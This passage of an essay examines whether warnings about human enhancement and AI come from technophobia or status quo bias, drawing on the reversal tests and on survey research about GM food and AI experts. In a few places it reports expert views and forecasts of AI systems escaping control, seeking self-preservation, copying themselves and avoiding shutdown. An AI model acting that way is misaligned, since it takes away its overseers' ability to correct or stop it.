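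The last answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On this view we have no general reason to create cleverer people, and a very large enhancement might replace an existing person with someone else. Bostrom and Ord point out that practically nobody would eat lead paint to become less intelligent. If losing a little intelligence would be bad for us, they ask, why wouldn't gaining a little be good? They are less sure about very large changes, though they note that growing up is also a very large change.

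Some objections pass the test. One is that if a treatment made everyone four inches taller, people would need new clothes, doorways and cars and would gain hardly anything. Bostrom and Ord also think Michael Sandel's objection may pass. He wants parents to be open to qualities in their children that they didn't choose, and he seems to believe that parents already have too much influence, so he isn't defending the current level of influence.

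The President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, came close to applying this test to its own argument. Its report *Beyond Therapy* suggested that a very long life might be worth less, and so asked whether we had already lengthened life too much. The council then said that it would not want to shorten the average lifespan but did not consider the present one ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it needs to give an argument for that. The council might say that it had only raised doubts about longer lives without reaching a conclusion, in which case the test wouldn't apply to it yet.

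### Poison in the water

Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, is meant especially for critics who rely on transition costs or person-affecting ethics. In its opening scenario, a poison gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it or find other water. It will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. Everyone will then gradually become more intelligent than people were before the poisoning, unless they add more poison to the water, which would be absurd.

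In general terms, the test goes like this:

1. Someone thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad.
2. Imagine that some natural cause is about to lower it, and ask her whether we should intervene to keep it where it is.
3. If she says yes, imagine that the cause is about to disappear, and ask whether we should then undo our intervention.
4. If she says no, there is a strong case for making the same intervention even without the natural cause.

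When the poison disappears, people will have to rewrite school curricula and get used to being cleverer, just as they would after an ordinary enhancement. Someone who still refuses to poison the water has therefore accepted these disruptions and accepted that existing people may change. Bostrom and Ord think her judgement also takes account of evolution and risk.

Christian Weidemann argued in 2009 that the double reversal test can confuse matters, because in practice the important question may be how transition costs compare with the benefits. The test leaves out the cost of the treatment. Suppose that treating everyone costs 120 units, that gaining ten IQ points is worth 100, and that losing ten points would do 150 units of harm. With poison in the water, people should pay 120 to avoid losing 150. Once the poison has gone, they have no reason to give up the ten points they have gained,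 which are worth 100. But without the poison, they would have been wrong to pay 120 for those points. Bostrom and Ord can reply that the treatment in their story is affordable. The double reversal test therefore answers worries about living in a cleverer society better than worries about the cost of creating one.

The refusal to poison the water could also be a kind of status quo bias, since it means leaving things alone. We can test this by changing the story so that the poison will keep flowing unless someone closes a valve. In this version, intelligence stays at its present level unless someone acts to raise it. Nearly everyone would still close the valve. A critic might object that removing a poison feels like curing people, whereas the original treatment feels like enhancing them. The critic would then have to say why this difference matters, since the people in the story are as intelligent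 as people were before the accident.

### Who owes whom a reason?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, complained in 2007 that the reversal test forces people either to believe that the present value is the best one or to endorse enhancement. He also thought it put the burden of proof on the wrong side. People who warned about climate change had to produce evidence of the danger, he pointed out, while here the people who decline to plan for an unknowable future have to defend themselves. He compared this with creationists' demand that schools teach their doctrine because biologists can't prove evolution absolutely.

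The four answers are a way out of Nordmann's two choices. The test also applies only to people who have judged that a change would be bad, so someone who thinks the subject premature can decline to answer. Nordmann's better objection is that we can't improve human beings by treating them as a collection of separate quantities. Tightening or loosening one string on a guitar that is in tune makes it sound worse, although it might sound fine if we tightened all six. If human abilities depend on one another in this way, the present level of one ability could be best as long as the others stay the same. A much better memory, for instance, might make life worse for someone who couldn't put an old humiliation out of her mind. A critic who makes this objection still has to show that our abilities suit one another at their present levels.

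In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the reversal test and clarify what burden it imposes. He also thinks that opponents of enhancement can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believe. He rejects Nordmann's comparison because the evidence against enhancement is nowhere near as extensive as the evidence for evolution. But he doubts the story about *Australopithecus*. People in some non-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones, so greater intelligence may have lengthened our ancestors' lives without making them happier. He also doubts that biotechnology could make people kinder as well as more intelligent, which matters if intelligent people are still selfish.

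The critic's burden needs clarifying because Bostrom and Ord describe it in two ways. They first ask the critic to explain why changing the quantity can't improve our position, but elsewhere they ask only for a good reason to think that the present value is a local optimum. The second demand is fairer, since hardly anyone could prove that no change would ever help. The test is also limited to quantities that can vary by degrees. It doesn't fit Kass's objection to cloning a child at all, because there is no smaller or larger amount of cloning one child.

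A thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, accepts this burden and tries to meet it. It grants that greater intelligence might benefit the person who has it, but objects that the best-off would probably get the treatment and the worst-off would not, which would probably cause serious injustice to those who couldn't afford it. Bostrom and Ord had considered inequality, and asked whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. If not, they say, a critic must explain why the intelligence of the wealthy is now just right. The critic can answer that brain damage would deprive everyone of good doctors, while enhancement would help the rich keep power for themselves. Because these harms are separate, the level that best balances them could be near the present one. But the critic needs evidence that the second harm would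 be large, and free treatment for everyone would largely remove it.

Conservatives have another answer, beyond Bostrom and Ord's four. *Enhancing Conservatism* (Roache and Savulescu, 2016) traces it to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who defended inherited institutions against revolution. On this view, customs contain the wisdom of many generations, so we should trust them over the schemes of any one thinker. Rebecca Roache and Julian Savulescu reply that the wish to be cleverer and stronger is itself part of our tradition. They add that traditions contain conflicts and that people change their minds. Raymond Vande Wiele, for example, sabotaged a colleague's attempt at IVF and about ten years later became co-director of an IVF clinic. Burke's argument also applies better to marriage or parliament than to the average level of intelligence, because no generation ever tried different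 averages and kept the one that worked.

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Jacob Nebel, 2015) argues that favouring the present is sometimes fully rational. It relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something as good or better. For example, in the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's ten children and later gives him ten more. Job would have reason to wish that the first ten had lived even if the new children were cleverer. Nebel suggests that a critic of enhancement could argue similarly for preserving our existing ways of life, which either an increase or a decrease in intelligence might damage.

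Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence may matter more. The comparison with Job is also limited, because an enhancement doesn't kill anybody. Cohen's principle is most relevant if people would lose something they now love, such as a craft or a kind of friendship. The critic should be able to say what that is. Nebel treats the reversal test as fallible evidence of irrational bias, since an unbiased person can fail it and a biased person can pass.

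### What if an enhancement made people more grateful?

Roache and Savulescu devised a different test for bioconservatives. They borrow Francis Fukuyama's term "factor X" for all the qualities that bioconservatives fear enhancement would destroy, including wisdom, humility, dignity and gratitude for what we have been given. They then imagine a technology that safely increases these qualities. People who used it would be the kind of people bioconservatives wish we all were.

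Roache asked Sandel in conversation whether he would object to an enhancement that increased people's appreciation of life as a gift, and Sandel answered that he doubted it was possible. A bioconservative who rejects even this enhancement can't say that it is wrong because it makes people arrogant or ungrateful. She must object to the means, or to something else about the change.

He may be right, because someone who takes a treatment to become open to what she hasn't chosen is choosing that openness, and the treatment might produce only an imitation of it. We can avoid this difficulty by imagining a measles vaccine that unexpectedly makes parents more accepting of their children. Nobody would have set out to master human nature. If Sandel would keep using the vaccine, he objects to the motive for enhancement and not to changing people by technology. If he would want to withdraw it, he needs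 a reason other than mastery or lost gratitude.

Roache and Savulescu also consider a reply that bioconservatives might make, that enhancement is dehumanising because it teaches us to see a person as a set of capacities to adjust. Kass complains that biotechnology separates our abilities from the activities that give them meaning, and people with disabilities already suffer when others see only the disability. Roache and Savulescu take this worry seriously but point out that it is a prediction, which nobody can confirm in advance, though it might justify caution.

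Bioconservatives might also reply that people can have too much humility and gratitude. If everyone became humble and content in the same way, society might lose the disagreement and originality that John Stuart Mill thought it needed, and people might notice too late to reverse the change. Roache and Savulescu answer that some enhancements could increase originality. They add that, since bioconservatives complain that there is too little humility and gratitude now, this reply would justify stopping at some level but not refusing to start. They conclude that neither reply supports a complete ban.

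After the test, a bioconservative can still respectably argue that some ways of acquiring a quality are wrong however good the quality is, just as it is wrong to pass an exam by bribing the examiner. She must then explain what is wrong with acquiring a quality through enhancement, and listing the good things that enhancement would destroy no longer helps.

### Does reversal work on warnings about AI?

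Bostrom and Ord wrote about human enhancement, so applying their test to AI is an extrapolation. It isn't obvious which quantity to vary, but one candidate is the speed of progress. The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for the means to slow development were not claiming that the present speed is best, so the test gives us no reason to suspect them of status quo bias. Someone who thinks AI companies should go neither slower nor faster does need to explain why the present speed is best. Because the status quo in AI is rapid change, a bias in its favour would lead people to dismiss warnings.

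A second candidate is the power of the most capable AI system. Someone might want to freeze it at today's level because stronger systems could escape human control, and yet not want to go back to weaker ones, because people would lose useful tools. She has to explain why today's level is the best. She can answer that the risks differ, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| Change from today's systems | Benefit | Change in expected loss from extinction | Overall |
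|---|---|---|---|
| One step weaker | −10 | −1 | −9 |
| One step stronger | +10 | +100 | −90 |

Here extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 units. The stronger system raises the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 100 units. Going back lowers the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, an expected gain of 1 unit. Both changes are worse than staying put. This is Bostrom and Ord's argument from risk, so they would have to accept it as an answer. But the answer depends on the numbers. If the stronger system raised the chance of extinction by only 0.05 percentage points, the expected loss would be 5 units and the step would be worth taking.

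The example also raises the old suspicion about coincidence, because the danger would have to begin just above the level we happen to have reached. She can reply that she doesn't know where it begins. We can continue later if we stop too early, but nobody can undo extinction. Waiting therefore has value even if the next step is probably safe, though it can also do harm if, for example, people die of diseases that a better system would have helped to cure.

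We could test whether a critic of AI is merely attached to the present by asking what she said five years ago. If she thought then that AI systems were already as powerful as they should ever be, and says the same now about much stronger ones, the limit she sets has risen with the technology. She may have learned from experience that the earlier steps were safe, but in that case she should be somewhat less worried about the next one.

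The reversal test has little force against the two-premise argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. That argument is about systems far beyond today's, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. In foggy hills, it would be a coincidence if every single step led downwards, but not if you were lower after walking thirty miles. Someone can also accept both premises without thinking that today's AI is ideal, since she could believe that slightly better systems would be wonderful but vastly better ones would kill us.

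### Someone who fears technology could pass

A person who fails the reversal test hasn't given a reason for preferring the present level, and may be biased towards the present. That doesn't show that she fears technology, since people can prefer what they have without fearing the alternative, like the students who kept their mugs instead of trading them for chocolate. She may have a good reason that she can't yet put into words, although Roache and Steve Clarke count that difficulty as a warning sign.

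A thorough technophobe could easily pass the test. She wants fewer machines in her life, so she doesn't have to explain why the present number is best. People who are attached to the present may also be attached to its technology. A man who wants to keep his petrol car, and will consider neither an electric one nor a bicycle, may have a strong status quo bias without being afraid of cars.

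## What do surveys and experiments show about fear and opposition?

The reversal test examines what a person says about a technology, so it can miss fear. Psychologists have asked many people directly what they feel about a technology and whether they want to ban it. Much of this research concerns genetically modified (GM) food, where researchers have looked unusually closely at which emotion, if any, lies behind the opposition. The findings may not carry over to apocalyptic arguments, because few people expect GM food to end humanity.

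### "No matter how great the benefits"

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed 859 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. They asked whether people opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether the law should prohibit it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it". The researchers excluded 56 people who gave contradictory answers. Of the rest, 64 per cent opposed such engineering, and 71 per cent of those opponents were absolutists, meaning they also agreed that it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. Absolutists made up nearly half the sample.

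Everyone also read four short scenarios about somebody eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. A separate questionnaire measured how easily participants were disgusted in general. Absolutists scored a third of a standard deviation higher than other opponents, which is a small difference. If you picked one person at random from each group, the absolutist would be the more easily disgusted about 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For an absolutist and a supporter, the figure would be about 69 per cent.

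Scott and colleagues compared several possible predictors of support for legal restrictions and found that it was much more closely related to perceived risk than to disgust. With the other predictors held constant, people who were one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.55 standard deviations higher in support for restrictions, compared with 0.12 for disgust at the scenarios. Perceived benefits and trust in institutions were not significant predictors. So the people who wanted restrictions were mainly those who thought GM food was dangerous, which is slightly odd because nearly half the sample had said that the size of the risk made no difference.

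People don't simply feel disgust at anything they condemn. When the same respondents answered similar questions about fishing that kills dolphins, 72 per cent opposed it absolutely, and anger rather than disgust distinguished these absolutists from other opponents.

Scott and colleagues also tested whether arguments could change an absolutist's mind. In a pilot study of 355 people, some rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness among the world's poor, before answering the questions about prohibition. Of this group, 29 per cent were absolutists, compared with 35 per cent of those who answered the questions first. The study was too small to show whether this six-point difference was a real effect or due to chance.

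### Disgusted, or creeped out?

Scott and colleagues measured disgust and anger but not fear. Edward Royzman suspected that this omission had affected the result. People also use the word "disgusting" for things that merely annoy or worry them.

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania to imagine seven unpleasant events, such as a cockroach running across the floor or shaking a stranger's sweaty hand. The students did this in two sessions three weeks apart. In one they rated how disgusting each event was, and in the other they rated more specific reactions, such as gagging or feeling creeped out. Three weeks after the second session, they filled in what looked like an unrelated survey of political attitudes. It asked whether they favoured restrictions on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research no matter how great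 the benefits or how small the risks. The delays made it harder for students to guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers to fit.

The table gives the correlations between these reactions and absolutist opposition:

| Reaction to the seven events | GM food | All three technologies |
|---|---|---|
| "Disgusting" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feeling creeped out | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Skin crawling, wanting to shake something off | 0.18 | 0.15 |
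| Nausea, gagging, loss of appetite | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Wanting to run away | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Royzman and colleagues concluded that the emotion behind the opposition was a kind of fear, an unease about threats that are hard to make out. But although feeling creeped out predicted opposition better than nausea and gagging did, the ordinary word "disgusting" predicted it just as well. The students' wish to run away, which the researchers also included as a sign of fear, was unrelated to their opposition.

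A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation in opposition. The students' moral outlook was a better predictor. Concern for purity correlated at 0.35 with opposition to GM food and at 0.46 with opposition to the three technologies together. For traditional values, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.39.

Royzman and colleagues cite a survey of about 1,200 Americans by Dan Kahan, in which people who worried about GM food also tended to worry about armed carjackings and children drowning in swimming pools. This suggests a generally anxious temperament. These people may worry too much, but "technophobe" would be a poor description of them.

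Inbar and Scott (2018) replied in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear* that defining disgust as nausea and gagging is too narrow. They argued that disgust evolved to protect us from disease, which we can catch by touching a wound as well as by eating rotten meat. They also doubted that "creeped out" meant fear. When Royzman and colleagues had asked 42 of the students what the phrase meant, the students associated it with nervousness about a possible threat. But the students were explaining the phrase on its own, and someone who feels creeped out by a stranger's red sores may not be afraid.

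Inbar and Scott also asked 1,559 people in the United States, Germany and France to choose the facial expression closest to their own when they imagined somebody eating GM food. For a GM apple, 23 per cent chose a disgusted face and 19 per cent a frightened one. For GM salmon, the figures were 31 and 20 per cent. Disgust was more common than fear for both foods, but for the apple more than half the respondents chose one of the other two options, an angry face or a neutral one.

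Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, then showed how much depends on the choices people get. They assigned 922 Americans at random to three ways of reporting what they felt about genetic engineering for food:

| How people answered | Share reporting disgust |
|---|---|
| Chose between "angry" and "disgusted" | 62.2% |
| Chose from 12 feelings, including "grossed out" and "neutral" | 2.8% |
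| Described their thoughts in their own words | 1.7% |

In the first group, even people who didn't oppose the technology chose "disgusted" 54 per cent of the time, presumably because they had to choose something. When absolutists could choose from 12 feelings, 27 per cent said they were suspicious, 22 per cent worried and 2 per cent afraid. Among those who answered in their own words, about one in seven mentioned any emotion.

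The longer list has faults too. It used "grossed out" instead of "disgusted", and it split unease among options such as "suspicious", "worried", "creeped out" and "afraid". Cusimano and colleagues also asked about the technology in general, whereas Inbar and Scott described somebody eating the food, which is more likely to disgust a reader.

The two sides agree that people who find more things "disgusting" are somewhat more likely to oppose GM food. They disagree about whether the feeling is really disgust and whether it contributes to the opposition. Neither side has shown that fear causes opposition. Cusimano and colleagues say their claim was about people's sensitivity to possible hazards, and they deny having claimed that fear is the main reaction to GM food or the cause of opposition.

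### Absolutists on both sides

A later survey of 1,599 people found even higher rates of absolutism among opponents. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports that 81 per cent of American opponents, 87 per cent of German opponents and 93 per cent of French opponents wanted a ban regardless of the consequences. These absolutists cared more about the issue than other opponents did and were more willing to campaign on it. Slides from their 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, appear to describe the same research and put absolutists at roughly half of all Americans, three-quarters of Germans and 85 per cent of the French.

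These people are not necessarily technophobes. Most opponents of torture would also reject it whatever its benefits, and nobody thinks they have a phobia. An absolutist might hold a principle about nature or about corporate control of farming. She might also not believe the survey's assumption that the risks are minor. In the free-text answers that Cusimano and colleagues collected, 60 per cent of absolutists wrote only about harm and risk. Someone who opposes GM food because she thinks it causes cancer may tick "no matter how minor the risks" to show how strongly she objects.

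Some supporters of genetic engineering also agree with absolutist statements. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, gave 636 Germans three such statements that matched their own side of the debate. One statement for supporters was that the law should allow genetic engineering of plants "regardless of how great the risks and how small the benefits". On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of their three statements and supporters with 1.42. Opponents were clearly more absolutist, even compared with supporters who held their view equally strongly. But if absolutism is a sign of technophobia in opponents, it should also be a sign of technophilia in supporters.

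Jauernig and colleagues also gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which psychologists use to test whether people stop to think. Opponents solved an average of 0.86 puzzles and supporters 0.82, so there was no sign that opponents were less reflective.

### Does opposition extend to other technologies?

A general fear of technology should extend beyond food, and the Pennsylvania students who wanted to restrict GM food also tended to want to restrict nuclear power and stem cell research. The published statistics imply a fairly high average pairwise correlation among the three views, about 0.46.

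This is some of the best evidence for a general aversion to technology, but the three statements had almost the same wording. A student who likes firm rules, or who tends to agree with survey statements, would have agreed with all three. The researchers could have checked for this by adding a similar statement about something other than technology, such as killing dolphins.

Americans as a whole don't treat new technologies alike. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults about AI and human enhancement, and it published the results in March 2022:

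| Technology | Good for society | Bad for society |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of facial recognition | 46% | 27% |
| Gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease | 30% | 30% |
| Driverless cars | 26% | 44% |
| Brain chips to improve thinking | 13% | 56% |

The rest were mostly unsure. If a general dislike of technology had been the main influence, we might expect the figures for all four to be more similar. But we can't tell from these totals whether the same people rejected both brain chips and driverless cars.

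In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied a more extreme case, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. They asked 952 participants across four studies to judge it morally. People who cared a lot about purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn it. Readers and viewers of science fiction were more likely to approve, although critics often trace the fear of machines to science fiction. People who were more anxious about death were also more accepting of the technology, perhaps because it offers a way to avoid dying.

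Some questionnaires on technophobia and AI anxiety are poorly suited to testing whether technophobia motivates people who warn about AI, because they include fears of the kinds of dangers those people warn about. Khasawneh's technophobia scale includes the fear of a machine revolt. Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang's 2019 AI anxiety scale includes the fear that AI may get out of control and malfunction, and puts it under "sociotechnical blindness", Johnson and Verdicchio's name for a confusion about AI.

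Researchers also often use such scales to predict whether people will use AI or learn about it, which is different from whether they expect it to cause a catastrophe. A retired teacher may refuse to talk to a chatbot because it makes her feel stupid, without ever thinking about human extinction, while a programmer who uses AI all day may expect it to cause a catastrophe. In the Chinese twin study, unease around robots was almost unrelated to anxiety about losing control of AI, which suggests that the two attitudes can be quite separate.

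Even strong worry doesn't always lead to rejection. In 2018 researchers asked 1,233 people in Dublin about cars driven entirely by AI. A large majority worried about collisions, hacking and system failure, and 26 to 32 per cent were very worried about each. Yet 39 per cent said they would definitely or probably use such a car as their main transport once available. Another 39 per cent said they would not, and 22 per cent were neutral.

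Some respondents must have been both worried and willing. If three-quarters of the sample were worried, for example, the overlap was at least 14 per cent of the sample. Respondents also expected benefits, such as less stress and fewer accidents from human error. The sample was young, with 44 per cent aged 18 to 24, and people may not act on what they say about a future car. Still, a critic can't assume that someone who fears a technology will oppose it.

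### What divides people who know about AI?

Members of the public rarely write philosophical critiques. Accusing experts of technophobia matters more than accusing the public of it, because governments and other people rely on experts' judgement.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Most (77 per cent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent thought people generally overstate such risks, and 42 per cent thought AI able to outperform the best human scientists was too far away to worry about.

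Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. One group saw future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while the other expected it to act like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about ideas from AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63 per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than we are), 15 per cent thought that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

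Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23. The survey included few safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. About 90 per cent of the people Field wrote to didn't reply, so experts interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

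Each expert also read one of four short texts, one of which came from Bill Joy's 2000 warning. None of the texts clearly changed what people thought. Field didn't measure fear, so a critic could still say that the worried experts were frightened. But the survey doesn't support the claim that their worry came from ignorance of the subject, because they were only slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning and knew more about the arguments.

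Opposition to GM food seems to show the reverse pattern. In a 2019 study, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the most extreme opponents of GM food scored lowest on a test of genetics but thought they knew the most. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Fernbach tested knowledge of facts that scientists accept, while Field asked about concepts largely developed by people worried about AI, such as instrumental convergence, which someone could understand perfectly and still think is wrong.

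For *Why They Disagree* (2025), Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak used several language models to break down experts' discussions of AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and moral values. Speakers who disagreed about extinction differed mainly over a causal question: whether designers can determine how a complex system will behave, or whether it may develop dangerous behaviour that nobody planned. They hardly differed about moral values. An analysis of public statements can't rule out a hidden motive, but it does show that the disagreement has content others can examine, and that people could take either side whether or not they were frightened.

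The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, went further and tried to bring the two sides together. In 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term predictions. For about eight weeks they read each other's arguments and discussed them. The institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

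| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

After the discussion, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. The researchers found little sign that the gap remained because the two groups had failed to listen to each other. Different expectations for the next few years explained only a little of it. The most useful short-term question was whether independent testers would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would probably close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

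The groups differed much more about the longer term and about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about machines cleverer than people. Yet when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or in human well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. So the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well. If fear explained the disagreement, it would have to make people expect disaster this century but have much less effect on their view of later centuries.

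In 2025 the institute checked the short-term predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. But participants who predicted those first few years well were about as worried about extinction as those who predicted them badly. These results therefore give little help in deciding which group to trust about the end of the century.

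### Does fear cause the belief, or the belief the fear?

None of these surveys of experts measured fear, and none of the studies that measured emotion was about philosophers. Anyone who uses the existing evidence to support the charge of technophobia has to assume that a weak finding about students imagining cockroaches also applies to philosophers such as Habermas.

The correlations don't show what causes what. Unease may lead people to think a technology is dangerous, thinking it dangerous may make them uneasy, or a third factor, such as distrust of the companies that make it, may cause both. Scott and colleagues think disgust and opposition probably influence each other. Their measure of general disgust helps a little to separate these effects, because an opinion about GM tomatoes is unlikely to make anybody more squeamish about everything else. But its correlation with support for restrictions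 was only 0.21.

Experiments show that fear can raise people's estimates of danger. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues used news reports and a writing task to make some of 973 Americans feel afraid and others angry. The frightened participants gave higher estimates of risk than the angry ones and planned more precautions. This supports part of the charge of technophobia, though the study concerned terrorism and the danger was real.

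Information can also change feelings. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were large often judged the risks to be smaller, without learning anything about them. The researchers thought the good news had made people like the technology more, and that people then relied on this feeling to judge the risks, which is called the affect heuristic. If so, a belief can produce a feeling that produces another belief. A person who reads a sound argument that AI is dangerous could become frightened and then overestimate other AI dangers it didn't mention.

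Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophic risks. But such headlines present a claim in an alarming way, so we can't tell whether the claim or the alarm raised readers' concern.

To separate them, researchers would have to change people's fear without giving them any information, and give them information without frightening them. They could recruit students of philosophy and computer science who had not yet studied the risks of AI or gene editing, and assign them at random to four groups. Before and after, the students would report how afraid they were of the technology and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. If only one of the two causes were at work, the results should look like this:

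| What the group receives | If fear produces the belief | If the belief produces the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening images of the technology, with no evidence of danger | Fear rises, then estimates rise | Fear rises, estimates stay the same |
| A dull technical report that it is dangerous | Little changes | Estimates rise, then fear rises |
| A calming exercise, with no evidence of safety | Fear falls, then estimates fall | Fear falls, estimates stay the same |
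| A dull technical report that it is safe | Little changes | Estimates fall, then fear falls |

The results would probably be mixed, but the researchers could compare the size of the effects. They would need a fifth group that received nothing and a measure of fear that didn't ask about beliefs, perhaps with a heart-rate check. They would also need to ensure that the students didn't treat the images as evidence. A film of a robot attacking someone might remind a student of real accidents, but menacing music over pictures of an ordinary data centre would give her no new information.

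A few minutes of fear in a laboratory may not resemble a dread that dates from childhood. The researchers could therefore follow the same students for ten years to see whether those who were most uneasy at the start were the ones who later published warnings. They could also record what evidence each student read during that time and whether it changed her mind.

Even then, the results would be averages. If frightening images raised the students' estimates by five percentage points, some estimates might have risen by twenty and others not at all. To show that fear had produced a particular philosopher's argument, a critic would still have to look at that philosopher's own record.
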